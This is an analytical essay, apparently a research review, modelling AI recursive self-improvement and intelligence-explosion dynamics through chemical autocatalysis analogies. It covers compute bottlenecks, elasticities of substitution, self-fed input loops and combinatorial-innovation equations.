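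Burtsev would also measure how long a development cycle takes and how much improvements at one company help the others. The paper also mentions proposals to track how widely researchers use AI, how it changes the way they spend their time, and how it affects later progress. Use is probably the easiest of these to record and the least informative, since AI could write most of a company's code without speeding up its progress.

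The uplift per point would be fairly easy to track. A company could ask the same employees the same question about each new model and compare their answers with the model's score. The existing self-reports allow only a crude estimate. Reported uplift rose from fourfold in March to about twelvefold in the autumn, while Anthropic's index gained perhaps 17 points. That comes to 6.5% per point, down from about 9% before, so these reports give no sign that the return is rising. But the fourfold figure was the median of a survey, while the twelvefold one is informal. If the true uplift in March was only twofold, the same calculation gives 10.5% per point, up from 4%.

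## What gets used up as AI improves itself?

Each ester molecule that splits uses up a molecule of water. Chemists usually ignore the water because there is so much of it that the loss makes no difference. The reactant that runs out first, called the limiting reactant, determines how much acid the reaction can produce.

AI research has several inputs too: undiscovered improvements, training data, computing power and researchers' time. Any of them could be the limiting input, but they don't all limit research in the same way. A reactant is used up as the reaction proceeds, so its amount limits the total product, whereas equipment limits only the rate. A reactor that can process at most 100 litres of ester an hour can still run for decades if the ester supply lasts. If fixed capacity were the only limit, growth would therefore change from exponential to linear and never level off.

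The difference between the two would show if all work stopped for a month. The ester would still be there afterwards, but the month of reactor time would be lost.

| Input | Does using it remove it? | What it limits |
|---|---|---|
| Undiscovered improvements | Yes, researchers can find each one only once | The total, within a given research approach |
| Training data | No, but a model learns less from repeated text | How good a model of a given design can get |
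| Computing power | No, the chips are free again when the job ends | The rate |
| Human research time | No, the researchers are back the next day | The rate, as long as AI can't do their tasks |

### Undiscovered improvements

Occasionally researchers know exactly how much improvement is left. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a kernel, a small program that carries out a basic operation, such as multiplying matrices, on a chip. If a kernel runs at 50% efficiency, better code can make it at most twice as fast. A programmer can calculate that kernel's remaining gain in advance, as a chemist can calculate a reaction's by weighing the ester.

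Training a model involves many such programs, though, and some have improved by orders of magnitude with no sign of a limit. Suppose that training has two steps of 50 hours each and that AI can speed up only one of them. Making that step ten times faster cuts the total from 100 hours to 55, and making it infinitely fast cuts the total only to 50. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a "growth spurt". Progress can speed up further progress while the step that AI is good at still takes much of the time, but it then stalls unless AI also improves the other step. They think such spurts are very likely, because AI will probably help most with the parts of research where testing an idea takes few resources.

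Improvements also differ in how hard they are to find, while one ester molecule is just like another. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare them to apples on a tree. People can reach all the apples but pick slowly. AI agents pick quickly and cheaply, but only up to a certain height. If h is the share of apples within the agents' reach, x_H and x_A are the amounts spent on people and agents, and r_H and r_A are the rates at which that money finds unpicked apples, the share left on the tree is

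h e^(−r_H x_H − r_A x_A) + (1 − h) e^(−r_H x_H)

With people alone, this expression reduces to e^(−r_H x_H), so each unit of effort uses up the same fraction of whatever is left, as in a simple uncatalysed reaction. The model therefore has a pool that gets used up, which Jones's equation lacks. The agents are like a catalyst that works on only one of two esters in a flask.

Suppose half the apples are within the agents' reach, and r_A is 1 and r_H is 0.1 per million dollars. After $2 million, agents alone would have picked 43% of the apples and people alone 18%. People would catch up at about $7 million, when half the apples are picked and the agents have almost none left within reach. The best plan is to spend the first $2.2 million on agents and the rest on people.

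Running the same agent again therefore adds little. In spring 2026, Cunningham and Shetty estimated, very loosely, that agents could advance well-studied optimisation problems by the equivalent of a week to a month of professional work before progress stalled.

How much an agent achieves also depends on how many of the easy improvements people have already made. In a public contest called the nanoGPT speedrun, programmers cut the time it takes to train a small language model from 45 minutes to 1.4 minutes. One human idea, a training method called Muon, saved 21%, while two contributions from AI systems saved about 1% each. Claude Mythos Preview achieved its 52-fold speed-up on test code that a skilled person could also improve quickly, so many easy improvements were still available. That result is little evidence of how much it could speed up code that experts have been improving for years.

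Each new generation of agents can reach higher, so in the model progress jumps after every release and then slows. If the agents are working on AI itself, the apples they pick also extend the next generation's reach. Suppose there are three apples in each centimetre just above the agents' reach, and each apple adds 0.4 centimetres to the reach of the next generation. Every step up is then 1.2 times as large as the last, and progress sustains itself. If the apples thin out to two per centimetre, each step is 0.8 times as large and progress fades. Apples that people have already picked don't count, which makes it harder for AI to sustain progress in a well-researched field.

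Agents can stall with most of the apples still on the tree if there is a bare stretch just above their reach. So the total number of apples, unlike the amount of ester in a flask, isn't enough to predict where progress ends. Cunningham and Shetty call their self-improvement model a proof of concept. It leaves out the help AI gives to human researchers and the chips that both need for experiments.

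### Training data

Training a model on a text doesn't destroy the text. A second pass teaches the model less than the first, because the model has already learned some of what the text contains. But a new model trained from scratch can learn from the whole text again, as if the reactants in a chemical reaction were replenished for each generation of models.

Data can still become the limiting input, because larger models need more of it. Under Chinchilla scaling, a rule that DeepMind researchers published in 2022, developers increase a model's size and its training data in equal proportion. Training compute rises with the product of the two, so using 100 times as much compute takes about ten times as much data. A fixed collection of text can run short simply because computing power grows.

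Researchers disagree about whether a lack of high-quality data will hold AI back. Cunningham and colleagues cite several who think it could, and one analysis which argues that most algorithmic progress helps models learn more from the same data. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that most software progress might come from better data. If so, much of the progress credited to better algorithms came from improving the raw material that models learn from.

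### Computing power

An experiment occupies some chips for a few hours or weeks and then frees them for the next one, so chips are a capacity, like the factory's reactor. They could still prevent a software-only explosion, in which AI keeps improving its own software on a fixed number of chips. That depends on the extent to which more or better researchers can make up for a shortage of experiments.

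Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how easily one input can replace another. It is the percentage by which a company that minimises its costs raises its ratio of computing to labour when labour becomes 1% more expensive relative to computing. Suppose the amount of computing is fixed. If the elasticity is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and enough labour can raise research effort without limit. If it is below 1, they are complements, and research effort has a maximum however many researchers there are.

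In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) add computing to Jones's equation as an input to research, and consider AI doing the research on a fixed number of chips. If labour and computing are substitutes, growth explodes when λ is greater than β, as before. If they are complements, research effort stops rising, and growth explodes only if β is negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find. Whitfill and Wu consider a negative β fairly implausible, because people could then have set off an explosion without AI.

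If the elasticity is exactly 1, there is no maximum, but more labour helps less. Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025) gives computing about two-thirds of the weight in research. This divides the return to research by about three, which puts it below the threshold of 1.

Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity of substitution between labour and computing power from 27 observations, each covering one year at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic or DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing had become much cheaper relative to wages, and computing power per employee had risen even faster than the relative price had fallen. They estimated an elasticity of 2.58, which makes labour and computing strong substitutes.

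However, researchers may need experiments close in size to the largest models, rather than computing as such. In a second version, Whitfill and Wu counted how many such experiments a company could run by dividing its research computing by the computing it used for training. They estimated an elasticity of −0.10. Negative values are impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

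The same spending can support both answers. Suppose computing becomes ten times cheaper and a company spends a larger share of its budget on it. Buyers who spend a larger share of their budget on something that has become cheaper are substituting it for other things. But if the leading models have meanwhile grown a hundredfold, an experiment on a model a tenth of their size costs ten times as much as before. The company is then spending a larger share of its budget on something that has become more expensive, which suggests that it can't do without these experiments.

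The second estimate also has a serious data problem. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research computing over time, so they assumed it was always a third of training computing, the ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. This assumption holds the number of near-frontier experiments constant, so the regression can pick up only changes in staff numbers. They warn that the result "could be badly wrong". Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different estimate for the same year, that OpenAI used 90% of its research and development computing for experiments and only 10% for final training runs. Using the wrong ratio would not matter if the true ratio had stayed constant, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it did.

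The first estimate uses better data, but Whitfill and Wu point out a sign that it is also wrong. If raw computing power were what mattered, accounting for the size of training runs should not have changed the answer, but doing so changed it completely.

### The case for a software-only explosion

Sceptics of a software-only explosion have also borrowed an elasticity from American manufacturing, where it is about 0.7 between labour and capital. In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson calculates what such figures would mean for AI research. If labour and computing have equal weight, the number of chips is fixed and the amount of labour is unlimited, the elasticity determines the greatest possible speed-up:

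| Elasticity of substitution | Maximum speed-up |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2-fold |
| 0.67 | 4-fold |
| 0.83 | 32-fold |
| 0.91 | 1,024-fold |
| 1 or more | No maximum |

The manufacturing figure would cap the speed-up at five or six times. Davidson finds it implausible that trillions of superintelligent researchers could do no better than that. They could design better experiments, stop unpromising ones early and learn more from small ones, and few such options exist in a washing-machine factory. Estimates of the elasticity also tend to come from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold, and they are based on the number of workers, not how clever the workers are. In a software explosion, AI labour would grow by several orders of magnitude and become cleverer.

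Davidson also argues that better algorithms let experiments use less compute, so a fixed number of chips can run more of them. Over the previous decade, the number of experiments the world could run near the size of the largest models fell, because training runs grew faster than the supply of chips. If these experiments were the bottleneck, algorithmic progress should have slowed, and Davidson sees no sign that it did.

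Davidson concludes that the elasticity is probably between 0.83 and 1, so chips would limit an explosion only in its later stages. He gives a 10–40% chance that software alone could produce the equivalent of a 100,000-fold increase in training compute within a year.

### Improvements that need large computers

The argument from the past decade assumes that algorithmic progress was separate from growth in computing power. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found that the two were closely linked. They began with an earlier estimate that language models had become 22,000 times more efficient to train between 2012 and 2023. Then they removed or replaced individual improvements in a small modern model and measured how much more computing it needed to reach the same score. Together, the improvements they tested accounted for less than a tenfold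 gain, and the researchers estimated that others in the literature added less than another tenfold.

Most of the missing gain seems to come from the transformer, the design behind today's language models. It began to replace an older design, the LSTM, in 2017. The transformer needed about 8 times less computing than the LSTM to reach an easy target, 29 times less to reach a harder one, and an estimated 77 times less at the scale of the largest training runs of 2017. Gundlach and colleagues attribute 88% of the gains they could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale, to the transformer and the switch to Chinchilla scaling. Their figures for large models are extrapolated from scaling experiments on models with at most 29 million parameters.

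During the decade that Davidson describes, growing computing power itself made existing algorithms look more efficient, as if a gram of ester produced more acid in a larger flask. Steady progress in that period therefore doesn't show that research could do without more chips. With a fixed number of chips, AI researchers could find every improvement that works equally well at every scale and still miss the largest gains.

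Epoch AI also sees these scale-dependent improvements as an obstacle to a software explosion. But it notes that some earlier analyses underestimated software progress, and correcting them makes an explosion look more likely. Josephson, in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, says a key question is whether the important improvements carry over from small models to large ones. Gundlach and colleagues' own experiments offer some hope that such improvements can be discovered with little compute, because the transformer's growing advantage was visible even in tiny models. AI researchers might spot the next such improvement by testing it at several small model sizes, but they would still need a large training run to get the full benefit.

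### Human research time

Researchers are also a capacity, but AI can gradually replace them. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models research as a collection of tasks, some of which only people can do. In this model, better technology makes AI cheaper to run on the tasks it can already do and reduces the share of tasks that need a person.

The second effect matters because the tasks are complements. In the strictest case, where people must do a tenth of the work and no amount of other work can replace it, even infinitely fast AI would make the project only ten times faster. Reducing the human share to a twentieth would raise the limit to twenty times. The model assumes a milder form of this bottleneck and leaves out the chips that experiments need.

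Cunningham and colleagues say AI agents may lack "taste", the judgment to choose worthwhile experiments. *TasteVal* (2026) compares this judgment in AI systems and human experts. Using many of Cunningham and colleagues' assumptions, it finds that progress in algorithms sustains itself if the return to researcher quality is above about 0.21, for almost any division of spending between experiments and AI researchers. But this holds only if AI does all the research. The tests also ran on a single chip and gave quick results, while leading companies run far larger experiments.

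If AI does take over the remaining human tasks, it will have removed the bottleneck on its own improvement. The acid produced by ester hydrolysis can't do the same, because it can't replenish the ester that the reaction uses up.

### Where progress could level off

AI can also run into a ceiling without using anything up. Ord's study for Forethought lists six possible ceilings:

- Intelligence itself has limits. Even a perfect reasoner would need experiments to learn about the world and might be unable to predict chaotic systems.
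- Intelligence also depends on resources. The best possible hardware and algorithms would still have only one star to draw on for a long time.
- The best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows.
- The best possible neural network may be far less intelligent than some other kind of program on the same hardware.
- Training data contains little about many subjects, especially things that people don't put into words.
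- Flaws in the AI that starts the process may bring it to a halt before it reaches any of the other limits.

One can describe any ceiling as a pool by calling the remaining distance S, but this only relabels the ceiling unless someone can measure that distance before progress slows. A programmer can do this for the kernel, but nobody can yet do it for anything on Ord's list.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* shows what such a ceiling would do to the reproduction number R, which has to exceed 1 for gains to amplify one another. Burtsev places the limit of the current research approach at 1 on a logarithmic scale of capability, with today's AI at 0. Research gets harder in inverse proportion to the distance left, so R falls to zero at the limit. At first, though, R can rise, because companies get better at turning AI's ideas into improvements. With Burtsev's illustrative values,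 it is

R = χa(1 − x)/2

where x is capability, a is the recursive gain, and the operational closure χ rises from a half towards 1 as capability grows. If a is 3, R starts at 0.75 and passes 1 when AI has covered 11% of the distance. It peaks at 1.06 and drops below 1 again at 30%. If a is 15, R starts at 3.75 and stays above 1 until 87% of the distance. However strong the feedback, amplification ends before the limit, much as the percentage growth rate in a second-order reaction peaks when half the pool is left.

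A short period of amplification can still have a lasting effect. Without feedback, AI in this model takes 24 years to get halfway to the limit and 96 years to reach 80% of it. When a is 3, it takes 13 years to get halfway and 25 to reach 80%. When a is 15, it gets halfway in 4.5 years and reaches 80% less than six months later. These times are not forecasts, because Burtsev had no measurements of a or χ.

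A new type of model or training method might also raise the limit and push R back above 1, so AI could go through several bursts of self-amplification with slow periods between them.

### Why the slowdown need not mirror the start

In the first-order flask, the slowdown mirrors the initial speedup because the rate, kSX, stays the same if S and X are swapped. This symmetry requires every molecule of ester to be equally reactive and the rate to be proportional to both S and X. AI research doesn't have to meet either condition.

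If some improvements are harder to find than others, the slowdown takes longer. In a flask with equal amounts of two esters, one of which splits ten times as fast as the other, 63% of the slower ester is left when 99% of the faster one is gone. The acid's percentage growth rate is then a fifth of what it would be in a flask with a single ester, the same initial growth rate and the same total amount of ester left. Burtsev's model without feedback slows down even more gradually. The remaining distance takes 24 years to halve, then 48 years to halve again, then 96. Progress is fastest at the start, so the curve isn't S-shaped.

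The point of fastest growth also depends on the order of the reaction, p. The product grows fastest at p/(p + 1) of its ceiling, which is a third for p = 1/2, half for p = 1 and two-thirds for p = 2. Ord's simplest way of adding a ceiling to growth with p = 2 gives 71% instead, because the slowdown comes from a braking term and not from a shrinking pool.

A forecaster who sees AI progress pass its fastest point therefore can't assume that progress is halfway to its ceiling. Ge and colleagues' logistic fit to METR's time horizons has that assumption built in, because a logistic curve always rises fastest at half its ceiling. If progress followed a reaction of order 2, the ceiling would be only 1.5 times the level at the fastest point. With an order of 1/2, it would be three times that level. If a chip shortage caused the slowdown, there might be no ceiling, only steady growth at the fastest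 rate the chips allowed.

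## What changes when the loop produces its own inputs?

A sealed flask holds a fixed supply of ester, whereas AI companies keep adding chips, data and money, and AI now helps produce some of these inputs. This is the most serious objection to comparing recursive self-improvement with autocatalysis, because a supply that is continually replenished may never run out. However, chemists also study reactions to which they keep adding reactants, and the equations for those reactions show how a growing supply affects the growth curve.

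### Autocatalysis in an open reactor

In a flow reactor, let D be the fraction of the volume that a pump replaces with fresh solution each hour, and S_in the concentration of reactant in the inflow. The equations, which Sakref and Rivoire use in a more general form, are

dX/dt = kSX − DX

dS/dt = D(S_in − S) − kSX

The product grows only while kS is larger than D. In a reactor full of fresh solution, S equals S_in, so a small seed survives only if kS_in is larger than D. A closed flask has no such threshold, and any seed will eventually convert everything in it.

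Suppose k is 1 and the inflow contains 1 mole of reactant per litre. If the pump replaces 1.1 reactor volumes an hour, the product disappears. If it replaces half a volume an hour, the reactor settles at 0.5 moles each of reactant and product per litre and makes 0.25 moles of new product per litre per hour. The closed flask with the same k and the same total reached that rate only at its fastest moment, while the reactor maintains it for as long as the pump runs.

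The amount of product in the reactor still levels off, but now because outflow has caught up with production. Half the reactant is still there, and the total amount of product ever made keeps rising at a constant rate.

AI development also has an outflow, since chips wear out and companies retire old models. But a good training method doesn't wear out, so a better comparison may be a flask that a chemist keeps adding reactants to without removing anything.

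### Four ways to feed a flask

If nothing flows out, and we ignore the extra volume, the equations become

dX/dt = kSX

dS/dt = supply − kSX

What happens in the long run depends on how the supply changes over time.

| Supply per hour | Pool S in the long run | Product X in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| None | Runs out | Stops growing |
| Constant, F | Shrinks towards zero | Grows linearly, by F per hour |
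| Rises from outside at rate g | Settles at g/k | Grows exponentially at rate g |
| Proportional to product, sX | Settles at s/k | Grows exponentially at rate s |
| Proportional to its square, cX² | Grows in proportion to X | Becomes infinite in finite time |

When reactant is supplied at a constant rate, the growing amount of catalyst soon converts it almost as fast as it arrives. If the flask from earlier starts with a total of 1 mole per litre and receives another 0.1 moles per litre of reactant every hour, after 20 hours it contains about three times as much product as the sealed flask ever made. But the product's percentage growth rate falls from 100% an hour at the start to 3.4% at hour 20 and 0.9% at hour 100.

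If the supply of inputs rises by 10% an hour, the product ends up growing by 10% an hour. Faster growth draws down the pool of unused inputs, which slows the product's growth, and slower growth lets the pool fill up, which speeds it up again. A catalyst with ten times the rate constant keeps the pool ten times smaller but doesn't change the final growth rate.

A supply of sX has the same stabilising effect, but the product brings in its own reactant. The curves for outside supply and self-made supply can look identical, but a chemist could tell them apart by suddenly doubling the amount of product. In the flask with outside supply, the extra catalyst soon uses up the spare reactant, and the added dose becomes a negligible part of the total. In the flask with self-made supply, doubling the product also doubles the supply, so at every later time there is twice as much product as there would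 otherwise have been.

In the last case, each doubling of the product, X, quadruples the supply. If c is 0.11 and k is 1, the pool approaches a tenth of the product. Of the 0.11X² that then arrives each hour, the reaction turns 0.1X² into new product, and the remaining 0.01X² keeps the pool growing in proportion to the product. The product becomes infinite about ten hours after X reaches 1.

The reaction in all these flasks has an order of 1, which rules out acceleration in a sealed flask. When the supply depends on the product, the exponent in the supply takes over the role of p. So whether AI progress will accelerate depends on how strongly the supply of inputs responds to better AI, and we can't tell just from the fact that those inputs are growing.

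### What feeds AI development?

Research uses up chip-hours, not the chips themselves. A fixed number of chips supplies chip-hours at a constant rate, so if progress depended on nothing else, it would be linear.

The number of chips isn't fixed. Genewein and colleagues estimate that over the past decade, investment in computing hardware has grown about 2.5-fold a year, while the computing power that a dollar buys has grown 1.5-fold a year. Together, these increase the supply of computing power almost fourfold a year. If the money and the hardware improvements all came from outside the loop, and if computing were the limiting input, AI progress would settle at the pace of this supply, however good AI became at research. If investors held their spending steady, the supply would still grow by half each year for as long as chips kept improving.

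Some of the money for chips already depends on AI's own success, because better models bring in revenue that pays for more chips. Cunningham and colleagues consider it self-evident that this happens within individual companies, even if AI has little effect on the whole economy. Suppose a chip costs $40,000 to install and earns $20,000 a year after running costs. A company that spends all these earnings on more chips increases its stock of chips by 50% a year without outside money, which is the sX case. Investors often pay today for revenue that they expect years from now. Their money looks like outside supply, but it would stop if better models stopped bringing in customers.

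If AI also designs a chip that does the same work for half the price, the company's growth rate doubles to 100% a year, so the rate s is no longer constant. If s keeps rising in proportion to X, the supply becomes proportional to X². *The Industrial Explosion* describes the same effect for robots that build robots. Their number grows at a constant rate if technology is constant, but the rate doubles if they become twice as easy to make.

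That essay tentatively estimates that self-replicating robots could double in number in about a year, given today's physical technology and plenty of AI labour. AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* estimates that the physical output of a fully automated economy would also double in roughly a year, compared with decades for output today. It uses input-output tables, the US government's accounts of what each industry buys from the others. Forethought's *How fast is post-AGI growth* gives the same figure using the same method, so it isn't separate evidence. All these estimates assume that machines can do the physical work, which is a much bigger step than automating software research.

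AI can also supply training data. Genewein and colleagues suggest that AI systems could get around a shortage of human data by learning from their own interactions with simulations and the real world. Twice as many systems would generate about twice as much data. Whether that doubles the useful supply depends on how much of the data is new to the next model.

Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* compares the loops through software, chip design and chip production. For each loop, it gives very rough odds that progress would accelerate once AI had fully automated it, ignoring regulation and other human obstacles. It also estimates how far each loop could multiply effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) before reaching physical limits.

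| Loop | Main delay | Chance of acceleration | Possible increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About 3 months to train a new model | 50% | 10¹² |
| Chip technology | Many months to produce new chips | 65% | 10⁶ |
| Chip production | Years to build new factories | 80% | 10⁵ on Earth, or 10¹⁴ with all the Sun's energy |

The slowest loop is the most likely to accelerate. Software progress requires new ideas, which get harder to find, but a robot workforce that doubles can build twice as many robots. That alone is enough for exponential growth, and any improvement in the robots makes that growth accelerate. Scarce materials could slow this growth, though Forethought argues that innovation has historically more than offset scarcity. For chip technology, it cites data in which each doubling of research effort led to about five doublings in computing power per dollar, compared with its corresponding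 estimate of 1.2 for software.

### How two weak loops can make a strong one

Forethought's probability estimate rises to 75% when the chip technology loop is added to the software loop, and to 90% with all three loops. The loops can reinforce one another, since better software makes every chip more useful and more chips let researchers test more software.

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) derives a condition for when a network of such loops accelerates. One can apply it by writing the elasticities in a table, as in this invented example with two inputs, software and chips.

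| Effect of an increase on... | 1% more software | 1% more chips | 1% more of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of software progress | 0.7% | 0.5% | 1.2% |
| Speed at which chips accumulate | 0.6% | 0.6% | 1.2% |

If the number of chips is fixed, 1% more software speeds up software progress by only 0.7%, so software's percentage growth rate falls. If software is fixed, 1% more chips speeds up chip production by only 0.6%, so the percentage growth rate of chips falls too. But when both increase by 1%, software progress and chip production each speed up by 1.2%. Their percentage growth rates then rise, and together they behave like a single product with an order of 1.2.

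Mathematicians call this 1.2 the dominant eigenvalue of the table. In most tables, the two inputs would have to rise by different percentages for each speed to rise by the same multiple of its own input's increase, but there is always a mix that works. Growth accelerates if the multiple is above 1. When each input falls short of 1 alone, the pair still accelerates if the product of the cross-effects is larger than the product of the shortfalls. In the example, the cross-effects give 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30 and the shortfalls give 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12, so growth accelerates.

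Suppose both inputs start at 1 and grow at an initial rate of 50% a year.

| Years | Software, with chips fixed | Chips, with software fixed | Each, when both grow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| 5 | 6.5 | 5.7 | 32 |
| 9 | 17 | 13 | 100,000 |
| 10 | 21 | 16 | Infinite |

Each loop fades on its own, so someone who studied them separately could wrongly conclude that AI progress as a whole must fade too.

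Davidson and colleagues model how progress in one field of research can make other fields more productive, and how higher economic output can pay for more research. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and only 5% of the work in other sectors led to a singularity within six years. They also found that bottlenecks don't prevent this if automation spreads to new tasks quickly enough. However, the singularity depends on growth having no ceiling.

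The earlier estimate of AI's current feedback, 0.56 against a threshold of 1, left out the economic loops and covered only the loop through better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues focused on that loop partly because they expect the economic ones to be slower. Their full condition adds two terms, one for the computing and data that revenue buys for training models and one for the computing it buys for research. Together, these terms would have to contribute the remaining 0.44 to reach the threshold.

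We can roughly estimate what that would take. By the definition of algorithmic efficiency, 1% more training compute raises a model's capability as much as 1% better algorithms do, which was 0.065 points on the Epoch index. If a company spends a constant share of its revenue on training compute, each extra point would have to raise revenue by about 7% for this channel alone to provide 0.44. Revenue would then have to roughly triple over the 16 points used in the calibration. That doesn't sound impossible for a fast-growing company, but only the growth caused by better models would count, and some of it may come at the expense of competitors. Nobody has measured the elasticities that the full condition requires.

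The condition also doesn't indicate how soon the acceleration would be noticeable. An elasticity measures only the size of a response, so a loop through new factories can count as much as one through new code even if it takes years to have an effect.

### Discoveries that make other discoveries possible

A company can increase its supply of an input, for example by buying more chips. Research may also add to its own inputs in a different way, if each discovery makes new ones possible.

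The theoretical biologist Stuart Kauffman studied something similar in autocatalytic sets, which are sets of molecules that help to make one another. Suppose a pond provides two building blocks, A and B. The chain AB catalyses the reaction that joins B to B, and the resulting BB catalyses the reaction that joins A to B. Neither chain copies itself, but both grow exponentially in number while building blocks are plentiful. In a table of elasticities, each would have an effect of 0 on itself and 1 on the other, and the dominant eigenvalue would be 1.

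Kauffman argued that such sets become likely once there are enough kinds of molecule, because the number of possible reactions grows faster than the number of kinds. Two kinds of building block can form 14 chains of up to three blocks, and there are 20 ways to make these by joining shorter ones. If chains can have up to ten blocks, there are about 2,000 chains and 16,000 ways to make them. If every molecule has the same small chance of catalysing any given reaction, a large enough collection will almost certainly contain an autocatalytic set.

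Kauffman later applied the same reasoning to inventions. *Dynamics of a birth-death process based on combinatorial innovation* (Steel, Hordijk and Kauffman, 2019) explains the "adjacent possible" as the set of things that could arise next, given what exists now. Nobody could build a space shuttle before there were rockets. Each invention adds to what inventors can combine, so the adjacent possible can grow even as people build some of the things in it.

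The TAP equation, named after the theory of the adjacent possible, counts these combinations:

M(t + 1) = (1 − μ)M(t) + Σ αᵢ × (number of ways to choose i items from M(t))

M is the number of items that exist, and μ is the fraction that disappears in each step, as carriages did after the car. The sum runs over pairs, triples and so on, up to all the items at once. αᵢ is the share of combinations of i items that yield something new, and it usually gets smaller as i increases.

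*The TAP equation* (Cortês, Kauffman and colleagues, 2022) begins with the extreme case in which every combination works and nothing disappears. The number of items then goes from 2 to 3, 7, 127 and about 10³⁸ in successive steps. If only 1% of combinations work, the number barely grows for a long time, then explodes after about 85 steps. Each new item at least doubles the number of possible combinations, because it can join any existing combination to form another. The wait for each new item is therefore at most half the previous one.

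Losses can prevent the explosion but rarely postpone it for long. With the 1% success rate and two items at the start, everything eventually disappears if the loss rate is above 0.5% per step. At 0.499%, the explosion still happens, after 504 steps.

Steel and colleagues use a version with chance events, in which larger combinations are much less likely to work. Starting from 10 items, the number of items takes 242 units of time on average to reach infinity. By their formula, growing from 10 items to 100 takes about 195 of those units. New items appear at a rate of about 0.1 per unit of time when there are 10 items, 1.7 when there are 100, and 21,000 when there are 1,000. When they let items disappear as well, seven of ten simulated runs exploded and three died out.

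The history of technology, from about a dozen stone tools to billions of products, also had a slow start followed by a sudden rise. Many models produce that shape, though, and Steel and colleagues mention that an outside cause, such as mass production, could have raised the rate of invention instead. In one run of their model, the number of later inventions that descend from each item follows a power law, meaning that most items have few descendants and a handful have very many. They propose looking for the same pattern in patents as a more specific test, but hadn't yet done so.

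The evidence against using the equation directly for research productivity is stronger. The equation implies that a constant number of inventors would make faster and faster progress because they have more to combine. Cunningham and colleagues cite findings of the opposite in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, where steady growth has taken ever more research. The equation and these findings can both be right if the number of inventions explodes but most of them add little, just as a thousand slightly different ways to train a model don't make it a thousand times as efficient.

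Someone also has to test the combinations. A hundred techniques form 4,950 pairs and two hundred form 19,900, but a team that can test only 1,000 pairs a year tests them at the same rate in either case. If a constant share of the pairs works, the team makes linear progress while its backlog grows. In chemical terms, the limiting reactant is then testing capacity rather than the adjacent possible. Cortês and colleagues suggest a logistic version of their equation, limited by the number of inventors, but leave it for future work. If AI did the testing, the number of tests could grow with the number of AI systems, which brings back the sX case, provided there are enough chips for the experiments.

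Recombining ideas can also lead to steady growth. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) models research firms that choose how far apart the ideas they combine should be. In the long run, each innovation multiplies knowledge by the same factor. More automation can change the growth rate without making growth explosive.

For forecasters, the most troubling version of the TAP equation adds inventions that improve on a single earlier one. Cortês and colleagues let these add 1% per step and made combinations extremely unlikely to work. Growth is then almost perfectly exponential for about 210 steps before it explodes. Combinations produce only about 1% of the new items when there are 10 items, but 84% when there are 20. Early data couldn't reveal the approaching explosion, just as early data from a flask couldn't reveal a ceiling ten times higher or lower. Steady exponential progress in AI is therefore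 weak evidence against either a ceiling or an explosion.

The adjacent possible also makes the pool harder to measure. A chemist can weigh the ester because it can take part in only one reaction. *Biocosmology* (2022) proposes this theory as an alternative to describing living systems by a fixed space of possible states, because evolution expands unpredictably into whatever existing things make possible. If AI research works like that, nobody can list or count the undiscovered improvements in advance.

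### Limits and delays

The supply sX that enters the flask has to come from somewhere. Suppose it comes from a tank containing an amount R. Then the total R + S + X is fixed, and the flask and tank together form a larger sealed flask. Growth continues at rate s until the tank is empty, and then levels off. A loop that produces its own inputs may therefore only shift the limit from chips to factories, and then to energy and raw materials.

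Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* projects that progress in software, chip technology and chip production will eventually level off, and that diminishing returns or regulation might slow it long before physical limits do. So the estimates of how far each loop could go are closer to upper limits than to predictions.

The estimates also vary a lot in quality. For software, Forethought assumes that training the first AI on a par with top human experts takes 10²⁹ operations, while a person learns with about 10²⁴. Matching human learning would therefore save a factor of 100,000. The remaining factor of ten million is a very uncertain guess at how far software could surpass the brain. The estimate for chips has a firmer basis, because physics sets a minimum energy for ordinary computing, known as Landauer's limit. Forethought thinks today's kind of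 chip can improve about a hundredfold, and that chips near Landauer's limit would be about a millionfold improvement on today's.

Capability has risen slowly with effective compute, so these numbers imply less progress than their size suggests. If the recent relationship continues, the factor of 10¹² from software would produce about four jumps the size of the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

If growth is steady, even a poor estimate of the limit is useful. With one doubling a year, chip production would reach its limit on Earth after about 17 years, or after 47 if it could use all the Sun's energy. A tenfold error in either limit changes the date by 3.3 years. But if growth accelerates, knowing the limit is no longer enough to estimate the date. All three loops together could multiply effective compute by 10²³ on Earth. That would take 23 years at the recent pace of about tenfold a year, but 11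 weeks at one doubling a day, which Forethought considers a conceivable maximum speed.

Explosive models are also more useful when the ceiling on growth is distant. Ord argues in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that if growth levels off many orders of magnitude above where it began, a model that predicts a singularity may fit for only a short time but still cover an enormous range of capabilities.

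The supply may also be slower than the reaction. If the earlier flask receives reactant at 0.1X an hour, the product at first grows by 100% an hour because there is already plenty of reactant in the flask. By the time the product reaches 1.3 moles per litre, slightly more than the sealed flask could make, it is growing by only 11% an hour. It is settling into slower exponential growth, although the curve looks as if it were levelling off.

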